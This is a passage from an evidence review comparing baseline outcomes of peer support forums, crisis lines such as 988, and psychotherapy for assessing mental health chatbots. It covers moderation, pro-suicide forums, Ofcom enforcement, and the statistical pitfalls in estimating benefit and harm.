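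*Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People* (Yuan, Davidson and colleagues, February 2026) is the most recent survey of the evidence for young people. It covers 38 studies of people aged 25 or under, including 17 that measured effectiveness and 28 that explored users' experiences. The results were mostly positive for symptoms and for outcomes such as hope and connection, and no study reported worsening symptoms. Young people reported less benefit from services without moderation or professional involvement.

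Yuan and colleagues did not pool the results in this review, so it provides no figure that an assessor could use. They also could not always tell whether a study was independent of the platform it evaluated. Several of the positive results come from programmes that included cognitive behavioural therapy or online counselling. An earlier review that they cite, limited to randomised trials of online peer support for young people, found positive effects in two of six trials.

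### A defensible range of benefit

For adults with depression or anxiety, an assessor could defend an average benefit of 0 to 0.2 standard deviations over no support. The lower figure fits the results of Dean and Kaplan, and the upper one is close to Yeo's estimate for forums. Griffiths' 12-month result is equivalent to roughly 0.4. An assessor could use it as an optimistic case to test whether the verdict changes, but it depends too heavily on the people who dropped out to be the main estimate. The range is less certain for young people because the adult trials may not apply to them.

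The range can be converted into numbers for the net harm formula. In the invented example of 100 people with low mood, 10 deteriorate with no support. If a forum improved everyone's outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, and changes in symptoms followed a bell curve, about 7 would deteriorate instead. The forum baseline would therefore lie between 7 and 10. If 8 people deteriorated with a chatbot, it could be slightly worse or slightly better than a forum, and we can't tell which from the existing trials. The calculation assumes that a forum helps everyone equally, but Lobban's interviews suggest that it helps many people and hurts some.

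The range is narrow because it leaves out improvement that would have happened anyway. Dean's forum group improved by 6.5 points, or about half a standard deviation, but people who had barely used the forum improved almost as much. Their improvement belongs in the estimate for no support, and only improvement beyond that should count as the forum's effect. An assessor who instead credited all 6.5 points to the forum would conclude that forums are an effective treatment and that a chatbot does serious harm whenever it draws people away from them.

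## Risks of online peer support and the effect of moderation

Forums can seriously harm a few members even if the average benefit is 0 to 0.2 standard deviations. The forum trials were too small to detect rare harms, so most of what researchers know about these harms comes from forum users and staff.

### How forums hurt people

*Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums* (Marshall, Booth and colleagues, 2024) is a realist synthesis, a type of review meant to explain why a service helps some people and not others. It draws on 102 documents and interviews with 18 people who run or moderate forums in Britain. It describes how harm can arise, but not how often it does.

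Posts about suicide or self-injury can upset readers or give them an urge to hurt themselves, which forum users call being triggered. *Exploring the Therapeutic Affordances of Self-Harm Online Support Communities* reports qualitative evidence of this from a survey of members, some of whom had come across words or pictures that triggered difficult thoughts and behaviour.

Some readers may also imitate what they read. Participants in *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* described groups that made self-harm look ordinary or even glamorous, and where members competed over how badly they hurt themselves. *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* cites research suggesting that some members feel they must keep injuring themselves to belong. These accounts are qualitative too. A correlation between forum use and self-harm would not show that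 forum use causes self-harm, because people who already hurt themselves have the most reason to join. Most research on the imitation of suicide concerns media that reach large populations, as *Helping or Hurting?* (2018) points out, and conversations between peers may have different effects. *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use* identified 26 studies of young people who viewed or discussed self-harm on social media, and found preliminary evidence of both harms and benefits.

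Marshall and colleagues describe a similar risk in eating disorder forums. People who feel judged elsewhere look for others who understand them, and may find a community that treats severe dieting as a sensible way to cope. The same forums can also offer useful advice. After a host website banned one of them, a former user missed the posts that had helped on days when eating felt impossible. This evidence is also qualitative.

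Bad advice is harder to identify, because people disagree about what good advice is. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), six mental health professionals reviewed chats between 12 trained peer supporters and a distressed client simulated by a language model. The professionals repeatedly found that supporters had missed signs of distress or offered advice too soon. Untrained forum members might well do worse. But the supporters could see AI-written suggestions as they typed, so their replies were not entirely their own, and the professionals judged them by clinical standards that peer support doesn't necessarily aim to meet. Because the client was simulated, the study also can't show whether such replies do harm. In one study listed in *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm*, members of a self-harm forum set up by researchers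 also tended to give unsolicited advice, though most of it was mundane and safe.

Marshall and colleagues conclude that stories posted online about failed attempts to get treatment may discourage readers from seeking it. But one moderator they interviewed credited people online with helping to write the letter to a doctor that led to treatment.

Anonymity also both helps and harms users. Another moderator recalled a woman who disclosed domestic abuse on an anonymous forum after keeping it from her midwife, her GP and her health visitor. But anonymity also protects bullies from the consequences of what they write. Hostile messages are easier to count than triggered urges, and one comparison of moderated and unmoderated chats, discussed below, provides evidence about these messages that is closer to causal.

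Getting no reply, which Lobban's interviewees found hurtful, may also drive people away. A forum host told Marshall and colleagues that about half of those who wait more than 24 hours for a reply don't come back. The host was recalling other people's data, and even an accurate figure wouldn't show that the wait made people leave, because some may have left when they felt better.

The evidence on the burden of helping is qualitative. Lobban's interviewees described this burden, and Marshall and colleagues quote one user who worried too much about other members and another who never posted about feeling hopeless for fear of triggering someone. The second user's silence matters for the baseline because a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might otherwise have visited a forum and not mentioned them.

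### Comments that precede suicidal posting

Researchers have used Reddit records to try to get closer to cause and effect. *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media* (De Choudhury, Kıcıman and colleagues, 2016) looked for signs that people who posted in Reddit's mental health communities would go on to post about suicide. *The Language of Social Support in Social Media* (De Choudhury and Kıcıman, 2017) then examined whether the comments people received made a difference.

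They identified 440 people who posted in mental health communities between February and August 2014 and then, in the following three months, in SuicideWatch, a Reddit community that supports people with suicidal thoughts. They compared them with 440 people who had not posted there. For each word or two-word phrase in the comments, they estimated how likely each user was to receive it, given everything that user had previously written and read in reply. They then sorted users into groups with similar probabilities and calculated, within each group:

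**effect of a phrase = share of recipients who later posted in SuicideWatch − share of non-recipients who did**

The reported effect is a weighted average across the groups in which recipients and non-recipients seemed comparable. People who received comments containing "depressed", "am sorry" or "pain and" were, respectively, 30, 53 and 58 percentage points more likely to post in SuicideWatch later. Those who received comments containing "gently" were 31 points less likely to.

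Two raters also read 200 comments containing the phrases with the most notable effects. Of the comments with apparently harmful phrases, 40% mainly acknowledged the person's feelings, compared with 5% of those with apparently protective phrases. The latter more often expressed confidence in the person or a sense of belonging.

It would be rash to tell forum members to stop saying sorry, because people presumably write "am sorry" or "depressed" to those who seem most unwell, and matching on earlier posts can't fully correct for that. De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledge that they may have missed such influences and decline to make strong causal claims. The outcome is also ambiguous, since posting in SuicideWatch may mean that someone is getting worse or that they are sensibly asking for help.

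The evidence for protective phrases is especially weak. De Choudhury and Kıcıman tested 11,278 words and phrases, so more than 500 could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and only two of the 20 protective phrases they list have z-scores that pass it. The effect sizes can also mislead, because half of the people in the sample had moved on to SuicideWatch, compared with about 1.5% (440 of 29,271) of the users they were drawn from. A gap of 58 points in this sample would be far smaller among ordinary users. An assessor should therefore treat these results as correlations and not use them to estimate how much harm forum comments do.

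### What moderation does

Marshall and colleagues found that moderators welcome newcomers, reply to people who might otherwise get no response, and direct distressing material to separate sections or add warnings to it. Moderators also remove posts that break the rules, and users are more likely to accept removals when moderators apply the rules consistently and explain them.

*The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) reports a natural experiment in which the developers of a mental health app closed an unmoderated chat service and, eight months later, opened a similar one with a moderator in every conversation. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of users' messages as toxic in the unmoderated service and 1.0% in the moderated one. Unmoderated conversations averaged about 26 messages, so they averaged more than one flagged message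 each, though a few conversations probably contained most of them. Users also wrote about twice as many messages when a moderator was present.

Nobody randomly assigned people to the two services, and the users were mostly different people. But the topics were similar, and the results still held when Wadden and colleagues adjusted for the season and the number of participants. The moderated service therefore probably caused at least part of the drop in toxic messages.

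It is less clear which part of the service had this effect. The moderators were psychology students whom the company trained and paid $15 an hour, and many of them acted as counsellors. About 60% of the moderated conversations involved only a moderator and one user, so the study partly compares peers with a trained listener. The study also measured only language. Users' wording became more positive during moderated conversations, but it started out more negative than in unmoderated ones and ended up no more positive.

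Strict rules also have drawbacks. When moderators delete posts about self-injury, some users disguise what they mean, and others leave for a forum with looser rules. One host told Marshall and colleagues about working for communities that immediately banned people in crisis. So an assessor who assumes that a suicidal chatbot user would otherwise find help on a well-run forum should check whether that forum would let them post.

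Some services for suicidal people restrict discussion of suicide. Marshall and colleagues describe a platform for young people with suicidal thoughts that automatically blocked posts about suicide and collected personal details so that staff could alert health services. Some users valued the protection, but others were frustrated that they could not talk about the experiences that had brought them there.

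Careful moderation doesn't remove every risk. Moderators of a Dutch suicide prevention forum deleted descriptions of self-injury and repeatedly directed users to crisis services. In a survey, 35% of participants felt better after using the forum and 12% felt worse, while 13% had used it to look for information about suicide methods. The researchers questioned whether the forum's benefits justified its harms, but we can't determine this from the survey because it had no comparison group.

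### Forums that promote suicide

Some forums encourage suicide and give instructions for it. They need a separate category because the people who run them promote this material, while on a support forum its presence is a failure of moderation.

In April 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into one of these forums, which it does not name. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), its running record of the case, shows that enforcement took months. The forum began blocking UK visitors in July 2025. In November the charity Samaritans found that people in the UK could still reach a copy of the site, and Ofcom made the case a priority again.

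On 13 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined the forum's provider £950,000 after finding illegal content that encouraged or assisted suicide, some of which had been on the site for years. The provider clearly knew about much of the instructional material, because it had pinned or reposted it. Ofcom did not have to prove that the forum had caused any particular death, because the law requires providers to protect UK users from such content regardless of what those users would otherwise have done.

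By 20 July the forum had tightened its block. Ofcom announced in *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) that the vast majority of UK users could no longer reach the site and that it had run out of legal options. The forum's provider had missed the June deadline for paying its fine, but an unpaid fine is not enough for Ofcom to ask a court to make internet providers block a site. It can do so only while the site is still breaking the law.

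Oliver Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, suggested changing both rules in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. He wants Ofcom to be able to seek orders against sites that have blocked UK users but could easily let them back in. He reported that Ofcom had fined 11 providers more than £7 million in total, and that two of them had paid, for a combined £135,000.

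Ofcom describes the forum as "reportedly linked with over 130 deaths in the UK" and cites the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity. The charity's *Missed chances, lost lives*, published in October 2025, attributes at least 133 deaths since 2019 to a substance that the forum promotes. Its foreword, by bereaved families and survivors, attributes all 133 to the forum as well as the substance. The charity's web page *Campaign Against Pro-Suicide Forums*, updated since then, links 164 deaths to the substance.

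These figures count deaths involving a substance, and nobody has shown that the forum caused all of them. Some of the people who died may never have visited the forum, and some who did might have died without it. The figures also leave out anyone whom the forum encouraged to die in another way, and the foundation believes that many deaths involving the substance went unrecorded. The forum could therefore have caused fewer or more deaths than the published figures.

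Coroners' reports provide better evidence that the forum contributed to some deaths, because a coroner learns far more about a death than a newspaper reader does. In England and Wales, coroners must write to organisations that could act to prevent similar deaths. The foundation reviewed 47 such reports on deaths connected with the substance or with suicide forums, and 30 of them raised concerns about the forums. All but one of those 30 date from 2019 or later, when the forum was growing. However, a coroner who warns about a forum has not established that the person would have lived without it, and part of the rise in reports raising concerns may reflect coroners learning what to look for.

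To estimate the forum's effect, researchers would need to compare total suicides among similar people with and without access to it. The UK block might make a rough comparison possible, but it was incomplete for its first year. In October 2026 the Home Office also proposed tighter controls on the substance. If these take effect, it will be hard to separate their effect from the block's.

These counts therefore need the same scrutiny as deaths linked to chatbots. A chatbot company can't treat the 133 deaths as lives it would have saved by drawing people away from the forum.

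### Three kinds of forum

"A peer forum" is too vague a baseline, so an assessor should distinguish at least three kinds. Nobody has surveyed the users of all three together, so the column on likely users is partly inferred from the forums' rules, the interviews and the coroners' reports.

| Kind of forum | Likely users | Known risks | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionally moderated | People who come through a health service or charity and accept its rules | Deleted posts, bans during a crisis, distressing posts that moderators miss | Moderate that moderation reduces hostility, from one natural experiment in live chat; weak on health, from interviews, uncontrolled surveys and a trial with heavy dropout |
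| Open and lightly moderated | People who want anonymity and quick access, or who have left stricter forums | Triggering posts, imitation of self-harm, poor advice, hostile replies or none | Weak: mostly interviews, plus matched comparisons on Reddit that cannot establish cause; one trial of unmoderated groups found no clear effect |
| Harm-promoting | People already thinking about suicide, many of them young | Encouragement, instructions and grooming | Strong that the content is dangerous; suggestive on individual deaths, from coroners' reports; no estimate of how many deaths such forums cause |

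The estimated benefit of 0 to 0.2 standard deviations applies only to moderated and open forums. Researchers have no comparable figure for forums that promote harm, and an assessor should assume that their users do worse than they would with no support. Even a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise use such a forum.

Which forum people use also depends on how ill they are. A student with exam nerves can post almost anywhere, but the best-moderated forums may delete a post from someone who wants to talk about suicide. An assessor who gives every user the same forum baseline may overstate the chatbot's harm to the people at greatest risk, whose real alternative could be much worse than the average forum. The survey of former Ash users can't correct this because it put online forums and social media in a single category.

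### Replies written with AI

Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *PEERPEN* that people replying on forums may turn to general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, when they don't know what to write, though they did not measure how many do. They built a writing assistant that could draft a reply or revise the user's own, put it in a page that resembled Reddit, and asked 15 people to use it to answer real posts from mental health communities.

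Participants found replying easier and felt more confident about it. If that held on real forums, fewer posts might go unanswered. But participants also expected that once such writing tools became common, readers would doubt even replies that people had written entirely by themselves. Readers could then be less sure that someone with the same problem had taken the trouble to answer, which is part of what sets a forum apart from a chatbot.

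The trials by Griffiths, Dean and Kaplan all took place before ChatGPT existed, so they describe forums where people wrote their own replies. They are a reasonable guide to a world in which chatbots never spread, which is the baseline for judging chatbots' effect on society. They are a poorer guide to what would happen if a parliament banned companion chatbots today, because forum members could still use general-purpose AI to write their replies.

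## Outcomes of crisis lines and therapy

Crisis counsellors and therapists have training that most forum members lack, but some calls go unanswered and some patients leave therapy after a session or two. An assessor who uses either service as a baseline needs outcomes for people who got the service as it actually runs and for similar people who went without it. Researchers have made many such comparisons for therapy but very few for crisis lines.

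### What callers say about crisis lines

Callers tend to feel better by the end of a call. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes Part 1* (Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,617 callers in crisis whom staff at eight American centres had classed as not suicidal. Their distress and hopelessness fell during the call and kept falling over the next few weeks. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) found that suicidality also fell during calls from 1,085 suicidal people. But only half of the non-suicidal callers and 35% of the suicidal ones took part in the follow-up.

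Some of these callers would have felt better later anyway, and studies of crisis lines rarely have a comparison group that could show how many. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that followed people for between a week and four years after contact. Most only compared callers before and after, and one was a randomised trial. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a more recent review, covers nine studies of telephone lines. All nine found less suicidal distress after calls, though they measured it quite differently.

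For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they called the US national line. Almost 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot.

The 88% cannot be the share of callers whose lives the line saved. Of the people interviewed, 111 said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. At least 57 of them must have credited the call with stopping them, even if everyone who did not credit it came from this group. The question's wording probably matters too, since asking to what extent the call had stopped someone invites agreement. When researchers in the 2007 study asked an open question about what had been helpful, only 11.6% of suicidal callers said the call had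 kept them from killing or harming themselves.

National totals support the same conclusion. The line received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, or 5.9 million a year. If only one in 20 came from a suicidal person, and each of those contacts had an 88% chance of preventing a death, the line would prevent about 260,000 suicides a year. That is more than five times the roughly 49,000 suicides that occurred in the country in 2023. Repeat callers could explain some of the excess, but hardly all of it. Many callers may mean that the conversation helped them get through the night, which is valuable but not the same as preventing a suicide.

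The sample also leaves out callers who needed emergency services, because counsellors did not invite them. Counsellors chose which of the other callers to approach, and people who disliked the call may have been less willing to give an interview.

The finding that 41% of callers had suicidal thoughts again before the interview is also hard to interpret. The figure was higher among people who had been most likely to act and among those already seeing a mental health professional, probably because they were more ill. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a study of a Chinese hotline, reports that 278 of the 1,656 high-risk young callers whom researchers managed to follow up (16.8%) made a suicidal act within a year. They were followed for less than five months on average, so the true share over a full year was probably higher. Neither figure shows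 whether calling helped, because there was no comparison with similar people who didn't call.

Text or online chat may be the closest crisis service for someone who would otherwise type to a chatbot. Gould and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which two-thirds of suicidal chat users found the conversation helpful and nearly half felt less suicidal at the end. These results look worse than those for telephone calls, but the chat surveys were automated, and people may be more critical on a form than when talking to an interviewer.

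### What happens during calls

Researchers who listen to calls can detect failures that callers don't notice. Mishara and colleagues (2007) monitored 1,431 calls to 14 American centres. *Established Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues) reports that counsellors did not ask 723 of the callers about suicidal thoughts. In 159 calls, counsellors knew that the caller was considering suicide and had a plan, but they asked whether an attempt was under way in only 30 of them. This fell short of professional guidelines and the centre directors' own requirements. The paper was written as the national line prepared new rules for its centres.

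The same callers often benefited in other ways. By the end, 52% were less confused about what to do next and 40% were more hopeful. A counsellor can comfort someone without noticing that they are in danger, so an assessor should not use callers' satisfaction as a measure of safety.

Kalafat's team followed up with 801 callers whom staff had classed as non-suicidal. Of these, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of those 52 said they had told the counsellor.

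Centres had until September 2007 to adopt the new standards, which require counsellors to ask about suicide. It is unclear how much practice has improved. Researchers later listened to 241 calls at ten centres for RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* and found that some centres still followed guidelines on asking about suicide much more closely than others. Nearly half of the callers became less distressed. Callers in Gould's 2025 study rated their counsellors highly for assessing risk. But the study included only people whom counsellors had already identified as suicidal, so it could not detect callers whom nobody had asked about suicide.

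Joiner and colleagues cite evidence that therapists and family doctors also fail to ask about suicide or to follow up on what patients tell them. An assessor who holds a chatbot to the written standard for crisis lines is comparing it with a service that many callers have not received.

### Unanswered contacts and emergency dispatch

In July 2022 the American crisis line replaced its ten-digit number with 988 and began to expand. Counsellors answered about 83% of calls that month and 90% in September 2025, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The line received 460,264 calls in September 2025, so about 46,000 went unanswered. Some of those callers will have changed their minds and hung up, so not every unanswered call was a failure of the service.

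The national average is a poor guide to what a particular person would experience. States answered between 57% and 100% of calls that month. Callers waited about half a minute on average throughout the period, but the average wait for a text reply varied by month from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. A chatbot replies at once, and someone who can't bring themselves to speak aloud may give up on a text line that takes 12 minutes to reply.

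In June and July 2024, a surge of texts and chats lengthened waits and lowered answer rates. Data from this period could help make up for the lack of controlled studies. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a line that doesn't answer, but they could compare people who made contact during the surge with similar people who did so shortly before it. The comparison would be misleading if whatever caused the surge also brought in people with different problems.

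Crisis line counsellors sometimes send emergency services to callers. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) tells centres to work with callers to keep them safe, but also to take every action necessary to prevent a death. Centres have applied such judgments unevenly. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in the 2007 data, centres started an emergency rescue for only 37.9% of callers who had already acted on their suicidal thoughts just before calling.

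A rescue can save someone's life, but it can also cause harm if police respond. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research on arrests, injuries and shootings after people called 911, the general emergency number, about a mental health crisis. Rescues against a caller's will appear to be rare on 988, but many people in a recent survey worried about forced hospitalisation, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. Fear of forced hospitalisation or the police affects the baseline even if it is exaggerated, because it can stop people from calling.

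The services a crisis line offers can also change between assessments. In July 2025 the Trump administration closed 988's specialised service for LGBTQ young people, which had received 69,571 contacts in its last full month. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services was restoring it under pressure from Congress. A gay teenager who confided in a chatbot during the closure could still have called the general line, but he could not have reached the counsellors trained for LGBTQ young people. An assessor should use the services open at the time as the baseline in his case.

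### Did 988 reduce suicide deaths?

The newest evidence on deaths is encouraging, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena used deaths from 1999 until the launch of the 988 crisis line to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide from July 2022 to December 2024. They projected 39,901 deaths, but 35,529 occurred, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the study in detail.

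The baseline here is the projection, so the result depends on the assumption that earlier trends would have continued. The researchers tested this assumption in several ways. Their conclusion did not change when they left out the pandemic years. England, which launched no comparable line in this period, saw no similar fall among young people. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect, stayed close to their projection.

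Suicides among Americans aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, fell 4.5% below projection. If that drop came entirely from causes that affected all ages equally, about 6.5 of the 11 percentage points would be left to attribute to 988.

The comparison between states suggests a smaller effect. In the ten states where answered calls grew most, by 146%, suicides among young people were 18.2% below projection. In the ten where calls grew least, by 24%, they were 10.6% below. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that more use of the line prevented more deaths. But a straight line through the two results implies deaths would have been about 9% below projection in a state where calls didn't grow at all. If so, growth in calls explains only about 2 of the 11 points.

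The remaining 30 states don't fit the pattern well either. The ten high-growth states contain roughly a sixth of the US population, so a national fall of only 11% means the fall in the 30 middle states must have been smaller than 10.6%, assuming the state and national projections are consistent. Yet calls grew faster in the middle states than in the bottom ten.

Counting calls could understate the effect, because the launch came with more than $1.5 billion in funding. Better staffing may have saved lives in states where the number of calls barely rose. But Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that states with high uptake may also be spending more on other suicide prevention. The data can't separate these explanations.

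Earlier research is also mildly favourable. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* cites Lester's 1997 meta-analysis of 14 studies of suicide prevention centres, which found lower suicide rates overall, though not every study showed a significant effect. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, a review that predates Patel's study, found some evidence that crisis lines prevent suicide.

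So a government considering cuts to 988 has good reason to fear that more people would die. But an assessor considering a chatbot user who might have phoned instead needs to know the benefit of a single call, which this evidence doesn't measure. Patel's estimate is for the effect of expanding an existing line on everyone aged 15 to 34, whether or not they called.

### What a referral to a crisis line is worth

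When a user mentions suicide, a chatbot may respond with the number of a crisis line. The benefit depends on what the user does next:

**value of a referral = extra share of users who make contact × share of contacts answered × average benefit of a conversation**

Extra callers are people who would not have called without the referral. Suppose a chatbot shows a crisis line's number to 100 suicidal users, and 10 of them are extra callers. If counsellors answer 90% of calls and one conversation in five makes a lasting difference, the referral helps about 2 of the 100. With 33 extra callers, it would help about 6.

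There seem to be no good figures for that extra share. The nearest is for referrals made by people. In Kalafat and colleagues' study, about a third of callers who were referred to mental health services had acted on the referral by the follow-up, roughly three weeks later. The share for chatbots might be higher, because calling a crisis line takes less effort than arranging an appointment. It might also be much lower, because Kalafat's callers had already phoned for help, and the half who answered the follow-up may have been more motivated than the rest. KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI about mental health did not follow up with a professional, but this doesn't show how often people act on a chatbot's referral, since most of those conversations may not have included one.

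Other evidence suggests that many users will ignore the number. Fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, according to MindSite News' *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (2026). In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. Some users may have turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to call.

A referral may not be what helps a caller. In Gould's 2025 study, about half the callers received a referral for mental health care, and they did no better on any of the three outcomes than callers who received none. Counsellors may have referred the people with the worst problems, which would hide a benefit. Callers who had made a plan for future crises more often said the call had helped them a lot, but they too may have differed from the other callers to begin with.

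If a chatbot shows 100 users a crisis line number and 10 call, the other 90 are still talking to the chatbot or have closed it. An assessor who gives the chatbot full credit for showing the number assumes that all 100 reached a counsellor. Companies could instead record how many users tap the number and, with consent, ask them a few days later whether they got through. They could also show the number in different ways to randomly chosen groups to find out which version leads more people to call.

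### How many people therapy helps

Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that therapy for adults with depression outperforms waiting lists by 0.95 standard deviations and usual care by 0.63. Its advantage over a pill placebo is smaller still. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing*, an article on Australia's publicly funded therapy scheme, reports that about 40% of depressed people respond to a placebo, and that 13 people need cognitive behavioural therapy for one more to respond than would on a placebo. That is about 8 more people in every 100, so about 48% would respond to therapy.

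People given a pill placebo also get attention from staff and the hope of getting better, so the extra 8 in 100 is what therapy adds beyond those. Someone who uses a chatbot instead of seeing a therapist may lose the therapist's attention as well, so the figure could understate what they give up. How much they lose depends on how much of the same benefit the chatbot can provide.

An assessor can compare a chatbot with therapy indirectly if researchers have tested both against the same kind of control. Therapy beats a waiting list by 0.95 standard deviations, so a chatbot that beat a waiting list by 0.5 would be about 0.45 worse than therapy. Subtracting 0.5 from therapy's advantage over usual care would wrongly give a gap of only 0.13, because usual care is a harder control to beat. Even the correct subtraction assumes that the trials recruited similar patients and measured symptoms at similar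 times.

*The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* found that 54% of young people given therapy for depression improved by more than measurement error would readily explain, compared with 32% of those in control groups. Therapy therefore accounted for the improvement of about 22 in every 100 young people treated, fewer than half of those who improved.

Therapy's advantage also fades over time. In the studies that reported later results, 44% of young people in therapy had responded after 6 to 12 months, compared with 33% of controls, but the two groups were similar after 13 to 24 months. Some controls may have recovered on their own or found treatment elsewhere. Comparing a chatbot with therapy over three months may therefore lead to a different verdict than comparing them over two years, although avoiding three months of depression is still a benefit.

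Results in ordinary clinics may be worse than in trials. The Australian article reports that about half of patients in real-world studies either get worse or do not improve. In 2021, patients in the Australian scheme averaged 5.4 sessions, fewer than in most trials. The results of a full course should not be the baseline for a patient whose real alternative is five sessions.

### Deterioration during therapy

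*Evidence-Based Practice and Psychological Treatments* reports that about 10% of patients get worse over long-term therapy, and that nobody knows how much of this decline is caused by the therapy. A patient may lose a job or a parent during treatment, or have an illness that was already getting worse before treatment began. Blaming therapy for every patient who gets worse would be the same mistake as blaming a chatbot for every user who does.

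In the trials with young people, 6% deteriorated in therapy and 13% in control groups, but therapy may still have harmed some patients. If the groups were alike at the start, therapy caused between 0 and 6 cases of deterioration for every 100 patients. It could have prevented 7 cases and caused none, or prevented all 13 that would have occurred without it and caused 6 new ones.

Researchers have used surveys to look for these patients, and the rates they find depend on what they ask. In a national audit in England and Wales, Crawford and colleagues (2016) found that 5.2% of patients reported lasting bad effects from therapy. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* cites that result alongside much higher ones, including side effects in 31% of Chinese patients who answered an online survey. In *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, which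 used a random national sample, 56.6% reported at least one negative effect they attributed to treatment.

The gap is mostly due to different definitions of harm. The most common complaint in the national sample was the resurfacing of unpleasant memories, which can be distressing but may also be part of effective treatment. Crawford's question about lasting bad effects is closer to what most people would call harm, though patients still have to judge for themselves whether treatment caused those effects.

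These surveys are not directly comparable with surveys of chatbot users, such as the one in which 9% had received a harmful response. A harmful response may do no lasting damage, and a patient who has suffered lasting damage may not be able to point to a particular remark. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question and account for how ill they were when they began.

Therapy's harms have received less scrutiny than those of drugs. *Evidence-Based Practice and Psychological Treatments* points out that the FDA requires drug makers to investigate and list adverse effects, while psychological treatments face no similar requirement. A chatbot company that publishes every complaint could therefore look worse than a clinic that never asks its patients about adverse effects.

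### Dropout and differences between therapists

Some people leave therapy early because it failed, but others leave because they feel better, can't afford to continue or dislike the therapist. A study that counts only those who finish may make therapy look better than it is. The solution is to follow everyone who was offered therapy, including those who never turned up.

Accounting for dropout from therapy can lower the estimate of a chatbot's net harm. In the invented example of 100 people with low mood, 10 deteriorate with no support. The trials with young people found that therapy cut the risk of deterioration by 60%, which would reduce the 10 to 4. If 30 of the 100 leave therapy too early to benefit, their risk stays at 10%, and the number who deteriorate would be 70 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.10 = 5.8, or about 6. If 8 people deteriorate with a chatbot, its net harm relative to therapy then falls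 from 4 in 100 to about 2. This correction applies only to dropout beyond what occurred in the trials, because trials that analyse everyone assigned to therapy already include some people who left.

Therapists also differ in how much they help, and patients rarely know in advance how good theirs will be. If differences between therapists account for 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes, the standard deviation between therapists would be √0.05, or about 0.22 standard deviations of patient outcome. Seeing a therapist one standard deviation better than average, instead of an average one, would then help a patient about as much as joining a peer forum does under the most optimistic main estimate.

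The average therapist is usually the right baseline for a regulator, because a rule affects patients of good and bad therapists alike. For a patient choosing between a chatbot and a particular clinic, that clinic's results would be more useful. Because all of a chatbot's users get the same model, a fault in it can affect more people at once than a bad therapist, who harms only their own patients.

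### Figures that can be compared with chatbots

Therapy trials give the most usable figures, if the chatbot trial has the same kind of control group and the same definition of improvement or deterioration. Crisis-line answer rates are also usable, because they show how often a call would have reached someone. Callers' opinions and rates of later suicidal thoughts have no comparison group, so an assessor can't turn them into a baseline risk for chatbot users.

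| Service | Outcome measured | Best estimate | Comparison | Main bias | Use in a comparison with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Caller says the call helped | 98% of suicidal callers | None | Excludes emergencies; satisfied callers may be likelier to take part | Only with chatbot users who answer the same question in the same way |
| Crisis line | Suicidal thoughts after the call | 41% within about two weeks | None | Callers were at high risk to begin with | No |
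| Crisis line | Calls answered | 90% nationally; 57% to 100% by state | None needed | Some callers hang up by choice | Yes, using the local rate |
| 988 launch | Suicide deaths at ages 15 to 34 | 11% below projection, of which 988 may explain only part | Projection from earlier deaths | Other changes at the same time | Not for individual users; relevant to decisions about funding |
| Referral by a crisis counsellor | Caller acts on a mental health referral | About a third within three weeks | None | Half of callers missing; all had already sought help | Only as a rough assumption to vary |
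| Therapy for adults with depression | Symptoms | 0.95 standard deviations over waiting lists; 0.63 over usual care | Waiting lists or usual care | Trials with striking results reach print more often | Yes, with the same kind of control |
| Therapy for young people with depression | Reliable improvement | 54%, against 32% of controls | Mixed control groups | Routine care may be shorter and less skilled | Yes, with the same threshold and period |
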